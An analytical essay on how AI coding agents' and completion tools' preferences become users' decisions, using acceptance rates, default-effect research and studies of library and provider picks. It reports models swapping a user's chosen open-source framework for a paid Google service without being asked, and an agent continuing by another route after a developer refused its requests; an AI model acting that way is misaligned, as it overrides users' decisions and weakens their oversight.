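# How accepted AI suggestions turn a model's preferences into decisions

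## How an AI proposal becomes the decision

An AI assistant often answers a request with something the user can accept unchanged, such as the next lines of a program, a reply to an email, or a recommended course of action. The user can reject it, but most requests leave some choices open, the system makes them, and a user who accepts the result accepts those choices too. If she accepts an option that the system favors and that she would not have chosen on her own, the system's preference has determined the decision.

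Suppose a developer types "add a database" into a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read a project's files, edit them and run commands. She does not say which database, and PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and MongoDB could all store her data. The agent installs PostgreSQL, connects the application to it, and reports that the work is done. The application runs, so the developer moves on, and the project keeps using PostgreSQL even though she never compared it with the alternatives.

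Real agents behave much like this. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 prompts that named no tool and recorded what it picked. Of the 125 responses with an identifiable database pick, 73 chose PostgreSQL and none chose MongoDB, though the agent often mentioned MongoDB or listed it as a second choice. In 136 of the 2,430 responses, the agent asked a clarifying question instead of picking. In June 2026 their firm, Amplifying, repeated the prompts with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and reported in *What Fable Actually Chooses* that 24 of 45 database picks were PostgreSQL. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to the vendors whose products the agents pick or pass over, so it has a commercial reason to present the picks as important. Its counts are easier to trust than its claim that coding agents have become gatekeepers of the software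 market.

### Terms

A *proposal* is an option that an AI system presents for a user to accept, such as a completion, a draft, a plan or a recommendation. It is also an *AI-proposed default* if it becomes the outcome unless the user makes an effort to change it. For example, PostgreSQL is an AI-proposed default if the system has already installed it, but only a proposal if the system recommends it in a chat window, because a developer who ignores the recommendation still has no database.

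A *model preference* is a model's stable tendency to propose one option over others that would also meet the request. The term doesn't imply feelings or hidden goals. The tendency has to be stable because a single installation could be chance; when Amplifying ran the same model on the same prompt and project three times, all three picks agreed in 73% of cases. The options need not be equally good, so a model can prefer PostgreSQL and be right to propose it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a protocol for a planned experiment, notes that candidate software libraries are rarely equally suitable, so it does not treat an even spread of picks as the neutral benchmark.

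The *baseline choice* is what the user would have chosen without the proposal. *Influence* is the difference between the choices users make with the proposal and their baseline choices. Nobody can observe both choices for the same user on the same occasion. An experimenter can estimate the difference for a group by giving the proposal to randomly selected participants and having the others choose with nothing filled in.

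*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts a donation experiment that shows why the second group matters. When donating was the default, 82% of participants donated; when not donating was the default, 42% did. Among participants who had to make an active choice, 79% donated. The 40-point gap between the two defaults therefore combines two separate effects. Compared with an active choice, the default in favour of donating raised the donation rate by 3 points, and the default against it lowered it by 37.

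The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Let $b$ be the share of users who would choose an option without any proposal, and let $k$ be the share of the remaining users who end up with the option once the system proposes it. If everyone in the first group still ends up with it, then

$$\text{influence} = (1-b)\,k.$$

In the donation experiment, $k$ is about 14% for the default in favour (3 of a possible 21 percentage points) and about 47% for the default against (37 of a possible 79). The default against had more people to move and moved a larger fraction of them. Under the formula, a proposal that matches what nearly everybody already wants can change few decisions, however readily people accept it.

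A better experiment would not remove one difficulty with the baseline. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, particularly with technology that adapts to them. A developer who has never thought about databases may have no earlier view for the agent to displace. For her, the baseline can only be what she would have ended up with if the agent had left the question open, whether by reading, asking a colleague or picking the first name she recognised.

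### What it takes to refuse

Proposals differ in what happens when the user does nothing. A code completion appears in grey after the cursor and disappears if the programmer keeps typing her own code. Doing nothing leaves the file unchanged, so the completion is not strictly a default. But accepting it is easier than writing her own code, because one keystroke inserts several lines that she would otherwise have to think out and type.

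A pre-filled message in a reply box is a default in the strict sense for the wording of the reply, but not for whether to reply. The user still has to send it, but once she decides to reply, the drafted wording goes out unless she edits it.

An agent's finished work stays in place unless the developer undoes it, which makes it the clearest case of an AI-proposed default. Undoing it also gets harder with time. In the first minute after an agent installs a PostgreSQL database and changes the files, the developer can discard the changes with one command. A month later, the application holds customer records in PostgreSQL tables and much of the code contains queries written for PostgreSQL, so switching to a different database requires a migration.

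Working practices can change this. Some agents ask for permission before they change anything (Ong and Vikati counted 68 such responses), and many software teams accept a change only after a colleague approves it. Under such a rule, someone must accept the finished work, just as someone must accept a completion. But the reviewer is comparing a working database with an unfinished task, because nobody has built the MongoDB version.

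### Why people keep defaults

Psychologists studied defaults long before language models existed, mostly using forms with a box that was either already ticked or left blank. The fullest summary is *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that covers 58 datasets and 73,675 people. Each study compared an opt-out condition, in which people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in condition, in which they got it only if they asked. Uptake was higher in the opt-out condition by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. The results varied a great deal. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant positive effect and ten showed no significant effect, while in the other two the opt-out default reduced uptake.

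Publication bias is a concern in the wider research on nudges, small design changes that include defaults. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimated average effect of a nudge from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04 after correcting for this bias. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) objects that an average near zero can hide large effects of particular nudges.

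Jachimowicz and colleagues work with three standard explanations of why defaults hold. The plainest is effort: keeping the option that is already there costs less than replacing it. Another is implied endorsement, meaning that people read the default as advice from whoever set it. The last treats the default as a reference point. People compare every alternative with what they already seem to have, and because losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, the alternatives look worse than they would on an empty page. (A related effect, anchoring, is the pull of a value or option seen first on a later judgement, beyond what its information justifies.)

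To find out which explanation mattered, two trained coders rated how strongly each explanation applied to each study's design. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated higher for endorsement and in studies rated higher for making the default a reference point, although the second result fell just short of significance in a robustness check. Effort made no detectable difference. This is surprising, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from it because the studies varied little in how hard it was to refuse the default. Governments do vary this difficulty, as in Chile, which first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card and later required a notarised statement.

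That gap in the evidence matters for AI proposals because refusing one can take as little effort as ignoring some grey text or as much as migrating a live database. The null result for effort is therefore weak evidence that effort doesn't matter for the developer with a month of data in PostgreSQL.

A developer may also keep a suggestion because she takes it as an endorsement. If she finds PostgreSQL in her project, she may reasonably suppose that a system trained on a huge amount of software has picked something sensible, and if so, keeping it is a sound use of advice. But she cannot tell how much the pick reflects the tool's quality and how much it reflects how often the tool appears in the training data. Ong and Vikati say they cannot separate the two either. Trust also matters. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had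 designed the choice.

The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI proposals, at least for pre-filled messages and finished work, but the figure of 0.68 does not. It compares opt-out with opt-in, and the donation experiment showed that this difference can be far larger than the difference between a default and a free choice. The literature search behind the figure also ended in May 2017, years before anyone had a coding agent. Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect, but could not test, that defaults have less influence on people with strong preferences. A developer who has used MongoDB for ten years will probably write "add MongoDB", and then the model's preference doesn't affect the choice of database.

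### The argument in four premises

With these terms the case for taking model preferences seriously can be set out as follows.

1. Models have preferences among workable options.
2. People accept many of the proposals that models make.
3. Many of the accepted proposals differ from the user's baseline choice.
4. Later review does not undo the difference.

Conclusion: model preferences shape outcomes.

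On the first premise, *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) gathers studies that found systematic preferences in model-written code for particular programming languages, libraries and cloud providers. The second premise concerns the *acceptance rate*, which is the number of accepted proposals divided by the number shown. Software can log this rate automatically.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which an acceptance rate cannot establish. Suppose companies A and B each have a hundred developers, an agent always installs PostgreSQL, and 90 developers at each company keep it. Without the agent, 60 developers at company A and 88 at company B would have chosen PostgreSQL. The acceptance rate is 90% at both, but the agent's influence is 30 percentage points at A and 2 at B. Someone who accepts all four premises for company A should reject the third for company B, even though the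 two companies look identical in the logs.

The fourth premise is needed because developers revise their software, and if they regularly replaced what the agent had put in, its preferences would have little lasting effect. An experiment by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gives some reason to think that early choices last. They gave four coding agents six small programming decisions, each with two acceptable answers, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. In a project with no relevant examples, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the comparable existing code did the opposite, the agents followed that code, again in 359 of 360 runs. Later agents are therefore likely to copy whichever choice enters a project first.

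The result calls for caution because the instructions asked the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, as many real projects do, and the decisions were much smaller than the choice of a database. When only one of the three most closely related files used the less common form, the agents adopted it in just 21% of runs. The same copying also overrides the model's preference in old projects, where the precedents come largely from people. The preference has the most influence in new projects, where there is nothing to copy yet.

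People can also deliberately reverse an earlier choice. When Zhu and colleagues added a written rule that named the wanted form and gave it priority over existing code, the agents complied and produced working code in 59 of 60 runs. This makes correction easy for new code, provided somebody notices that there was a choice to correct. In Amplifying's tests of Fable 5, 53 of the 163 components that the model wrote from scratch came with a note naming a commercial or open-source product that could replace them later. Amplifying reset each project after every prompt, so its tests can't show whether developers ever make the swap.

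None of the four premises is that the model wants anything. In *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack*, Ong attributes coding agents' picks to a mix of probabilities learned from training data, constraints of the environment, vendor influence and settings that users control. Zhu and colleagues attribute each default they measured to its being the most direct way to write the required behaviour in that language and framework. A default can influence decisions without having aims, as a pre-ticked box on a paper form does.

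A developer's acceptance of PostgreSQL does not show that it is the better database, though it may well be for most of the projects in which agents install it. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, point out that an action users prefer in the moment can still lead to poor results later. They would judge a coding assistant by whether the joint work produces correct, maintainable code under proper human oversight. A developer who keeps PostgreSQL because it was already there has not made that assessment, even if PostgreSQL would have turned out to be the better choice.

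## What acceptance rates show and what they leave out

The second premise, that people accept many of the proposals models make, is easiest to check for code completion, because an editor can log every suggestion it displays and whether the developer accepts it. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (2026), by Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, reports that Google's developers accepted 45% of completions over four weeks in March 2025. That is up from 37% in Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024) and 25% to 34% in its *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022). Google's developers now accept more than the third or less that was the old rule of thumb, though they still turn down more than half.

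Even this simple rate depends on which suggestions are counted. Tabachnyk and colleagues divide accepted completions by accepted plus rejected ones, and they count a rejection only if the completion stayed visible for at least 750 milliseconds. Excluding suggestions that developers type past sooner seems fair, since they can't reject what they haven't had time to read, but a company that counted every suggestion shown would publish a lower rate for the same behavior.

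The unit can matter even more for email. Suppose a mail program offers three short replies under each message, and a user taps one under 30 of 100 messages. She has used a suggestion for 30% of her messages but accepted only 10% of the suggestions, because she can take at most one of the three. A report could accurately give either number as the acceptance rate.

Developers accept suggestions more often when they have asked for them. With Transform Code, a feature of Google's editor, a developer selects some code and types a short instruction such as "add tests". Developers accept 68% of the resulting edits. Completions appear without a request, often while the developer is typing something else.

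The share of code that AI supplies is a separate measure, and it depends just as much on the denominator. In the same four weeks of March 2025, accepted completions made up 28.7% of the characters that Google's developers typed, pasted or accepted, excluding very large pastes. Excluding all pasted text raises the share to 70.6%. The two figures imply that out of every 100 characters, about 29 came from completions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. The same page could therefore support a claim that AI writes most of the new code at Google or a claim that it writes less than a third.

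Newer headline figures also cover agents. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* puts the share at 25% in 2024. The increase may well reflect a real change in how people at Google work, but a share of finished code doesn't count rejected suggestions. If an agent wrote ten versions of a function and the developer threw away nine, AI would still have generated all of the remaining code.

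### How a rate can rise without more acceptances

A company can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. In November GitHub released a new model for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the change a programmer will make next. In a test on live users, the new model displayed suggestions 24.5% less often than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 26.5% higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities to show a suggestion, developers accepted roughly 4% fewer suggestions from the new one ($0.755 \times 1.265 \approx 0.955$).

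The code editor Cursor made a similar change. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, or about 1% more acceptances overall. (Both changes are relative, and neither company gives the underlying rate.) Cursor now trains the model on users' acceptances and rejections, partly so that it makes no suggestion when a rejection is likely. Programmers get fewer interruptions, but the acceptance rate then describes the moments when the model predicted acceptance, which are also when the user is most likely to have wanted the same thing already.

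Acceptance also depends on how a suggestion is displayed. Google randomly assigned developers to see Transform Code's edits either in the old layout or in a cleaner one that highlighted only the words that had changed. With the cleaner layout, review time fell by 7% and acceptance rose by 2.2%, or by 4.5% for longer edits. These effects are small, but only the display differed, so developers' opinions of the underlying code probably don't explain them.

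Acceptance rates also give every proposal the same weight. A completion that closes a bracket counts as much as one that connects the application to PostgreSQL. The average accepted completion at Google adds 62 characters, about a line of code, and most lines of a program carry out a decision that somebody has already made. Copilot's developers originally tried to maximise the acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, they realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and they now also track how many accepted characters the programmer keeps. That is a better measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show influence either, since a programmer may keep a line because she would have written it herself.

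In *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024) analyzed a million multi-line completions shown to 59,000 Google developers. Developers whom Google had certified as style reviewers in a programming language had about 30% higher odds of accepting a suggestion in that language, other things being equal. Someone who would otherwise accept 25% of suggestions would therefore accept about 30%. Developers who had not recently used the language accepted somewhat less than those with a working knowledge of it. If acceptance were mostly deference, we would expect something closer to the opposite, with the people least able to judge a suggestion accepting the most.

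One explanation is that experts quickly recognise the code they were about to write. By contrast, a developer whom Brown and colleagues interviewed couldn't evaluate suggestions in C++ and so had very little trust in them. But experts may also write more conventional code, which is easier for a model to predict, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, many acceptances come from people who already wanted roughly what the model proposed, and in those cases the model didn't influence the decision.

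### Permission is not agreement

Users appear to approve agents' actions far more often than they accept completions. A coding agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a March figure of 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

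The difference makes sense because a permission prompt and a plan call for different decisions. Suppose the agent asks to run a command that installs PostgreSQL. The developer has to decide whether to allow the command on her computer, and she will probably say yes, because installing a well-known database is ordinary. The prompt doesn't let her choose MongoDB instead, and refusing would only interrupt the task. She sees a plan earlier, when she can still change the approach with one sentence and without throwing away finished work, so her answer to the plan is better evidence of what she thinks of the design.

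Some of the gap between 3% and 39% comes from the unit. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times while it carries out a single plan. If a plan leads to 30 prompts and the user refuses each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal is

$$1 - 0.97^{30} \approx 60\%.$$

A user who approves 97% of prompts may still object to something in many of her tasks. Her refusals probably cluster in a few sessions that go badly, so they would affect fewer tasks than if they were spread evenly.

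Anthropic also tested how much thought people give to an approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also arguing for asking users less often, which gave it a reason to stress how little attention prompts receive. But if most people approve an obviously dangerous command, their approval of a harmless one is very weak evidence that they have considered the alternatives.

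In the survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, just under half said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants next time, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. They make a similar point about refusals. One developer they interviewed refused several requests during a debugging session, but the agent carried on by another route. Refusing one action doesn't rule out the whole approach, and the developer may not have meant it to. For example, someone who refuses to give a PostgreSQL installer administrator rights may still want to use PostgreSQL.

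Coding agents make many decisions without asking the user. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Since August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans run by default without asking about each action. Acceptance rates don't count actions that nobody has to approve, even when those actions add something to the project, such as a database.

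### How much developers direct the work

A developer who approves an agent's actions without close review might still read the code carefully afterwards, and then the 97% would matter much less. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked separately about approving actions and reviewing code. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, 64 (61%) also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 65 of 97 (67%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

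This result is mixed evidence for the argument that models' preferences become decisions. It confirms that a careful developer may still click "approve", so we can't infer from approved prompts that nobody checks the design. But about half of the respondents said they find it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce. Reviewers looking for problems also have no reason to question a model's choice of PostgreSQL if the database works.

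Wu and colleagues also asked developers what makes them interrupt an agent. A wrong or overcomplicated approach was cited by 54%, and a risky or destructive command by 34%. So developers seem to care about the approach more than the approval figures suggest, at least when they think the agent has chosen badly. They may not object to, or even notice, a reasonable choice that differs from their own.

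Fifty-seven percent of respondents said an agent should pause and check in when instructions are ambiguous, but Ong and Vikati's agent rarely asked questions. A developer would not have found all of their prompts ambiguous, but agents probably settle some questions that their users would have liked to hear about first.

The best evidence against the argument comes from experienced developers. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 of them work with agents and surveyed another 99 for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Eleven of the 13 were building new features, and all 11 kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one had the agent polish a plan a person had written. Without being asked about control, 50 of the 99 survey respondents mentioned that they drive the requirements and the architecture.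 Respondents reported changing the agent's code about half the time on average.

If a plan specifies the database, the agent makes only smaller choices, such as which helper library to use, and the developer may not care much about those.

This result may not apply to everyone. Huang and colleagues recruited survey respondents from people active around AI tools on GitHub, and all of them had at least three years of professional experience. "About half the time" is the midpoint of a five-point scale from never to always, so it is a rough self-report rather than a count of edits. A developer can also change the code without changing the choice behind it, for example by renaming every variable in a file but keeping the same database.

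The observations suggest that developers have less control when the task is unfamiliar. Three of the 13 developers, all working on unfamiliar tasks, specified what they needed and let the agent lead the implementation. They watched the agent closely but didn't necessarily review the code. Two of them still rejected dependencies (outside software packages) that the agent tried to install, and refusals like these can protect a design choice. But noticing an unwanted package takes some knowledge, and a beginner who had never worked with databases would have less reason to object to PostgreSQL.

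### From acceptance to influence

None of these rates measures influence, because they leave out what users would have chosen without the suggestion. Suppose a tool suggests option X to 100 users, 40 of whom would have chosen X anyway, and 40 users accept the suggestion. The tool could have influenced anywhere from none to all of the 40 who accepted, depending on how many of them would have chosen X anyway.

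| Who accepts | Users who end up with X | Influence |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 40 users who already wanted X | 40 | 0 points |
| 40 users, whatever they wanted | 64 | 24 points |
| 40 users who all wanted something else | 80 | 40 points |

In the middle case, acceptance is unrelated to what people wanted. The 40 who accept get X, and the other 60 choose as they would have without the tool. Since 40% of those 60 wanted X, another 24 people choose it, and the total share with X is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$. The tool has raised that share from 40% to 64%, an influence of 24 percentage points.

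The acceptance rate is 40% in every row, but the lower two rows assume that users who want X and don't accept the suggestion choose X some other way, as a programmer does when she keeps typing and arrives at the same code. If the 24 such users in the middle case pressed the accept key instead, the recorded rate would be 64%, but the outcome would be the same. The calculation uses the share of users who accept regardless of what they wanted, which is 40% here, and a log does not separate them from the people who accept because they agree.

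In general, let $a$ be the share of users who accept regardless and $b$ the share who would choose X without the proposal. After the proposal, the share of users with X is $a + (1-a)b$. Subtracting the baseline gives

$$\text{influence} = a + (1-a)b - b = a(1-b).$$

This is the earlier formula $(1-b)k$ with $a$ in place of $k$, the fraction of the remaining users whom the proposal moves. The substitution works only if people who wanted something else are as likely to accept as people who wanted X. That is probably false in most cases, because we expect people to accept more readily when they like what they see. Using the recorded acceptance rate for $a$ would then overstate the true influence.

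The formula also assumes that the tool proposes X to everyone, that accepted options stay in place, and that people who don't accept choose as they would have without the proposal. The last assumption can fail in either direction. A clinician might delete a drafted reply to a patient but cover the same points in her own words, so the draft influences her even though no acceptance is recorded. Someone else might avoid X because he dislikes being told what to do.

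If we drop the assumption about who accepts but keep the others, we can still put limits on the influence. Call the recorded acceptance rate $r$. Influence then lies between $r - b$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $r$ and $1-b$. If $r$ and $b are both 40%, influence could be anywhere from 0 to 40 points. If $r$ is 90% and $b$ is 60%, it is between 30 and 40 points. So if we know the baseline, an acceptance rate above it shows that there was at least some influence.

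The calculation is easier when an agent has already installed X. A developer who wants PostgreSQL has no reason to remove and reinstall it, so practically everyone who ends up with PostgreSQL has kept the agent's installation. Influence is then $r - b$, the subtraction that gave the earlier figures for companies A and B.

For code completions, the baseline is probably often high. Google trains its completion model on detailed records of how its engineers edit code, to predict what the developer is about to type. Suppose 45% of developers accept a completion regardless of what they wanted. Influence is then 4.5 percentage points if 90% would have written the same thing anyway, and 31.5 points if only 30% would have. A tool that always guessed correctly would have a 100% acceptance rate and no influence. Better prediction may well account for part of the rise in Google's acceptance rate since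 2022, and that part doesn't reflect greater influence on developers.

We need a comparison group to find out which case we are in. For Transform Code, Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who adopted it during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. They estimated that adopters submitted 17.5% more code changes a month. They used existing records because a long experiment would have meant keeping the feature from some developers for a long time. The comparison measured how much work developers finished. To measure influence, a researcher would need to count how often different databases, libraries and designs appear in each group's work.

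## What it means for a model to prefer an option

A model can push many people's choices in one direction only if it tends to favor the same options across users. An agent that chose between PostgreSQL and MongoDB more or less at random would still change individual developers' decisions, but the changes would roughly cancel out. So the first premise, that models have preferences among workable options, needs its own evidence.

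### A test for preference

To test for a preference, an experimenter gives the model a request that several products could meet, without specifying which to use. She keeps the project and task the same but changes the wording, and she repeats each version several times because the model's output varies by chance. If the request lists the candidates, she also shuffles the list, since the model may favour whichever name comes first. If the model keeps choosing the same option across these changes, it prefers that option for that task.

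A model's apparent preference can depend on how the question is worded. Ong and Vikati put each of their questions to Claude Code in five phrasings. For package managers, the programs that download and update a project's libraries, the agent gave the same answer in all three runs of a prompt 93% of the time, but only three of the five phrasings led to the same top tool. Two people who each repeated a different phrasing would therefore have reported near-certain preferences, possibly for different tools. (Ong and Vikati's commentary lists package managers among the categories least sensitive to wording, but their table contradicts this.) Across all 20 categories, the top tool was stable across phrasings 76% of the time on average. For databases, all five phrasings led to the same top tool.

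The project has to stay fixed because the preferred option can change with it. PostgreSQL made up 90% of the database picks in a web application built with the Next.js framework and 77% in a Python data service. In an application that runs entirely in the browser, 70% of the picks were Supabase, a hosted service that combines a database with user accounts and file storage. "Claude Code prefers PostgreSQL" is therefore true for some projects and not for others. On some questions, the agent shows hardly any preference. When Ong and Vikati asked for real-time features such as live updates, three runs of the same prompt agreed only 40% of the time.

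### Five reasons for a regular pick

The test can establish a pattern, but not what causes it. If an agent installs PostgreSQL in nearly every new project, there are at least five possible reasons:

- The model's training data contain a great deal of code that uses PostgreSQL, so PostgreSQL is what the model is most likely to write next.
- PostgreSQL fits the project better than the alternatives do.
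- The model is more skilled with PostgreSQL, so its code for PostgreSQL has fewer mistakes than its code for MongoDB.
- The company that developed the model deliberately steered it towards PostgreSQL, perhaps because of a commercial deal.
- The model has something like an aim of getting people to use PostgreSQL, and works towards it in different situations and around obstacles.

Several of these reasons can apply at once. A good database attracts users, whose code ends up in training data, from which the model learns to use that database well. But the reason matters to a user who accepts the proposal. The proposal is good advice if the model picks PostgreSQL because it fits, but an advertisement if the model's developer has steered it for money.

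### Libraries and languages that the task did not call for

Fit is the easiest of the five to check, because a researcher can set tasks for which the usual favourite is unnecessary or a poor choice. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, did this with eight models, most of them released in 2024. (The peer-reviewed version, by Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026), appeared in July 2026 under the same title.)

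In the first experiment, the models wrote code for 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name any library from the reference solution. All eight models used the same three libraries most: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. No model used more than 39 libraries. Depending on the model, 35% to 45% of the tasks for which it imported NumPy had a reference solution that didn't use NumPy. One of the 525 tasks was to calculate the averages of some lists of random integers, which Python can do without any added library.

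The 45% is probably an overestimate of how often NumPy was unnecessary. NumPy may have been a reasonable choice for some tasks even though the reference solution didn't use it. The prompt also told the models to use at least one external library, which could have led them to import one they didn't need. Twist and colleagues tested the effect of this instruction by repeating the tasks with two of the models without requiring an external library. When the prompt made external libraries optional or didn't mention libraries, the models used much the same ones about as often. Imports clearly fell only when the prompt told the models to stay within Python's standard library unless an external one was strictly necessary, and the libraries they still imported came from the same familiar set.

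In the second experiment, Twist and colleagues described five programming projects that need high speed or close control of the machine, such as a trading platform with very short delays, and asked each model 100 times to "write the initial code". Compiled languages such as C++ and Rust usually suit this kind of work better than Python. But Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model ever used Rust.

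In 33 of the 40 combinations, the language a model recommended most highly was not the one it used most. For example, GPT-4o-mini put C++ first and Python fifth when asked to rank the best languages for the trading platform, but it wrote Python in all 100 responses when asked for the code. This mismatch makes it harder to defend Python as a sensible answer, though it could still be one. Someone who asks for initial code may want a quick sketch, and Twist and colleagues list readability and fast prototyping among Python's benefits.

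Twist and colleagues then added an instruction to list the best languages before choosing one, and to use the list to choose. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in C++ every time. So the model could produce a C++ program and ranked C++ above Python, but it didn't apply that ranking unless instructed to. This is good evidence that its 100 Python programs didn't come from a judgement that Python fitted best.

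The same models also favoured older libraries. They used pandas in 58% of the benchmark tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used the newer FastAPI, although FastAPI was gaining users' endorsements on GitHub much faster. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) reports a similar pattern in six models from 2024. When given 112 real programming questions, the models imported outside libraries with a median age of almost eight years. Old libraries have had more time to accumulate in training data, but their developers have also had more time to fix bugs, so we can't tell from a library's age which of these explains the models' preference.

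### Concentration on a few providers

A model can also prefer one company over others. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied which companies' services appear in model-written code. They tested seven models from 2024. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the figures are best read as historical. They wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, cloud hosting and payment processing. Some prompts asked for new code, while others supplied code that already used a service and asked the model to debug it, extend it or translate it into another language.

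For the new code, Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly each model spread its picks. They used the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Order the $n$ providers from least to most used, and let $p_i$ be provider $i$'s share of all the model's picks. Then

$$GI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(2i-n-1).$$

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and uses five providers 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times. The factors $2i-n-1$ are $-4$, $-2$, $0$, $2$ and $4$, so the weighted sum of the shares is $-0.08-0.06+0+0.20+3.20=3.26$. Dividing by $n=5$ gives an index of about 0.65. If the model had used each provider 20 times, the index would be 0. If it had used one provider every time, the index would be 0.8, because the maximum for $n$ providers is $(n-1)/n$.

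The median in the study was 0.80, which is high, but the index also depends on how many providers are counted. Zhang and colleagues count every provider that appears in any model's responses for a scenario. If other models had used five more providers that ours did not, our model's 100 programs would be the same, but $n$ would be 10 and the index would rise from 0.65 to 0.83. Gini values are therefore easier to compare between models in the same scenario than between scenarios.

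A high index doesn't show that the picks were bad. If one service were clearly the best, a model that always chose it would score close to the maximum.

The speech recognition results are more informative. The prompts asked for open-source services, but more than 78.7% of the programs used Google's services, and Zhang and colleagues describe Google Speech Recognition as proprietary and paid. This seems to fit the request poorly, though the mistake may be less obvious than it sounds, because in their main example the model's code accesses Google through an open-source Python library.

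Only the prompts with existing code already contain a choice of service. (GPT-4o wrote this code to stand in for a user's own.) If the model changes the service without being asked, it overrides a decision visible in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues began the project after this happened to one of them. He had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to debug a voice-control program for lights and heating. The model replaced Dragonfly, the free, open-source framework he was using, with Google's paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the same bug and kept Dragonfly.

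In the full experiment, the models made 11,582 such replacements, in 2.00% of responses. The rate was 0.3% when they had to add tests or a new function, and highest in debugging and translation, where models tend to rewrite more of the program. When Zhang and colleagues showed people examples of replaced services, 87% didn't notice the change and were willing to accept the code.

It is less clear that these replacements reflect a preference for particular companies. Google was the most common replacement, but it accounted for only 14.9% of cases, and the overall pattern didn't match the models' picks for new code. Some replacements are probably a side effect of rewriting too much. The user still loses the service she had chosen, even though the model may not consistently favour another.

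### What a coding agent picks in a new project

Ong and Vikati's February 2026 test of Claude Code is closer to current practice because the agent worked inside a project and could install what it picked. They used four small new projects and three Anthropic models: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The agent's strongest preference was for GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and releases code (CI/CD). The agent chose it in 152 of the 162 CI/CD responses from which Ong and Vikati could extract a pick, or 93.8%. For payments, it chose Stripe in 64 of 70 such responses, or 91.4%, and built its own mock payment screens in the other six. These percentages exclude responses with no identifiable pick, such as those where the agent asked a question instead. As shares of all the prompts in each category, they would be 84% and 71%.

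A model's preferred option can be to build something itself instead of using a product. Feature flags are switches that let a team turn on part of a program for some of its users. The agent wrote its own feature flag system in 55 of 80 cases instead of installing an existing one. In the Python project, it always wrote the login system itself. A preference for building can matter as much as a preference for a brand, because a developer who would have bought a ready-made service ends up with code to maintain.

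The exact numbers warrant caution because the report has not been peer reviewed and Claude Code itself read the responses and extracted the picks, so its errors could favor the options it prefers. In one example from the report, a user asks for a database and the agent recommends PostgreSQL together with Drizzle, a library for working with databases, but the extraction mistakenly records the pick as Drizzle.

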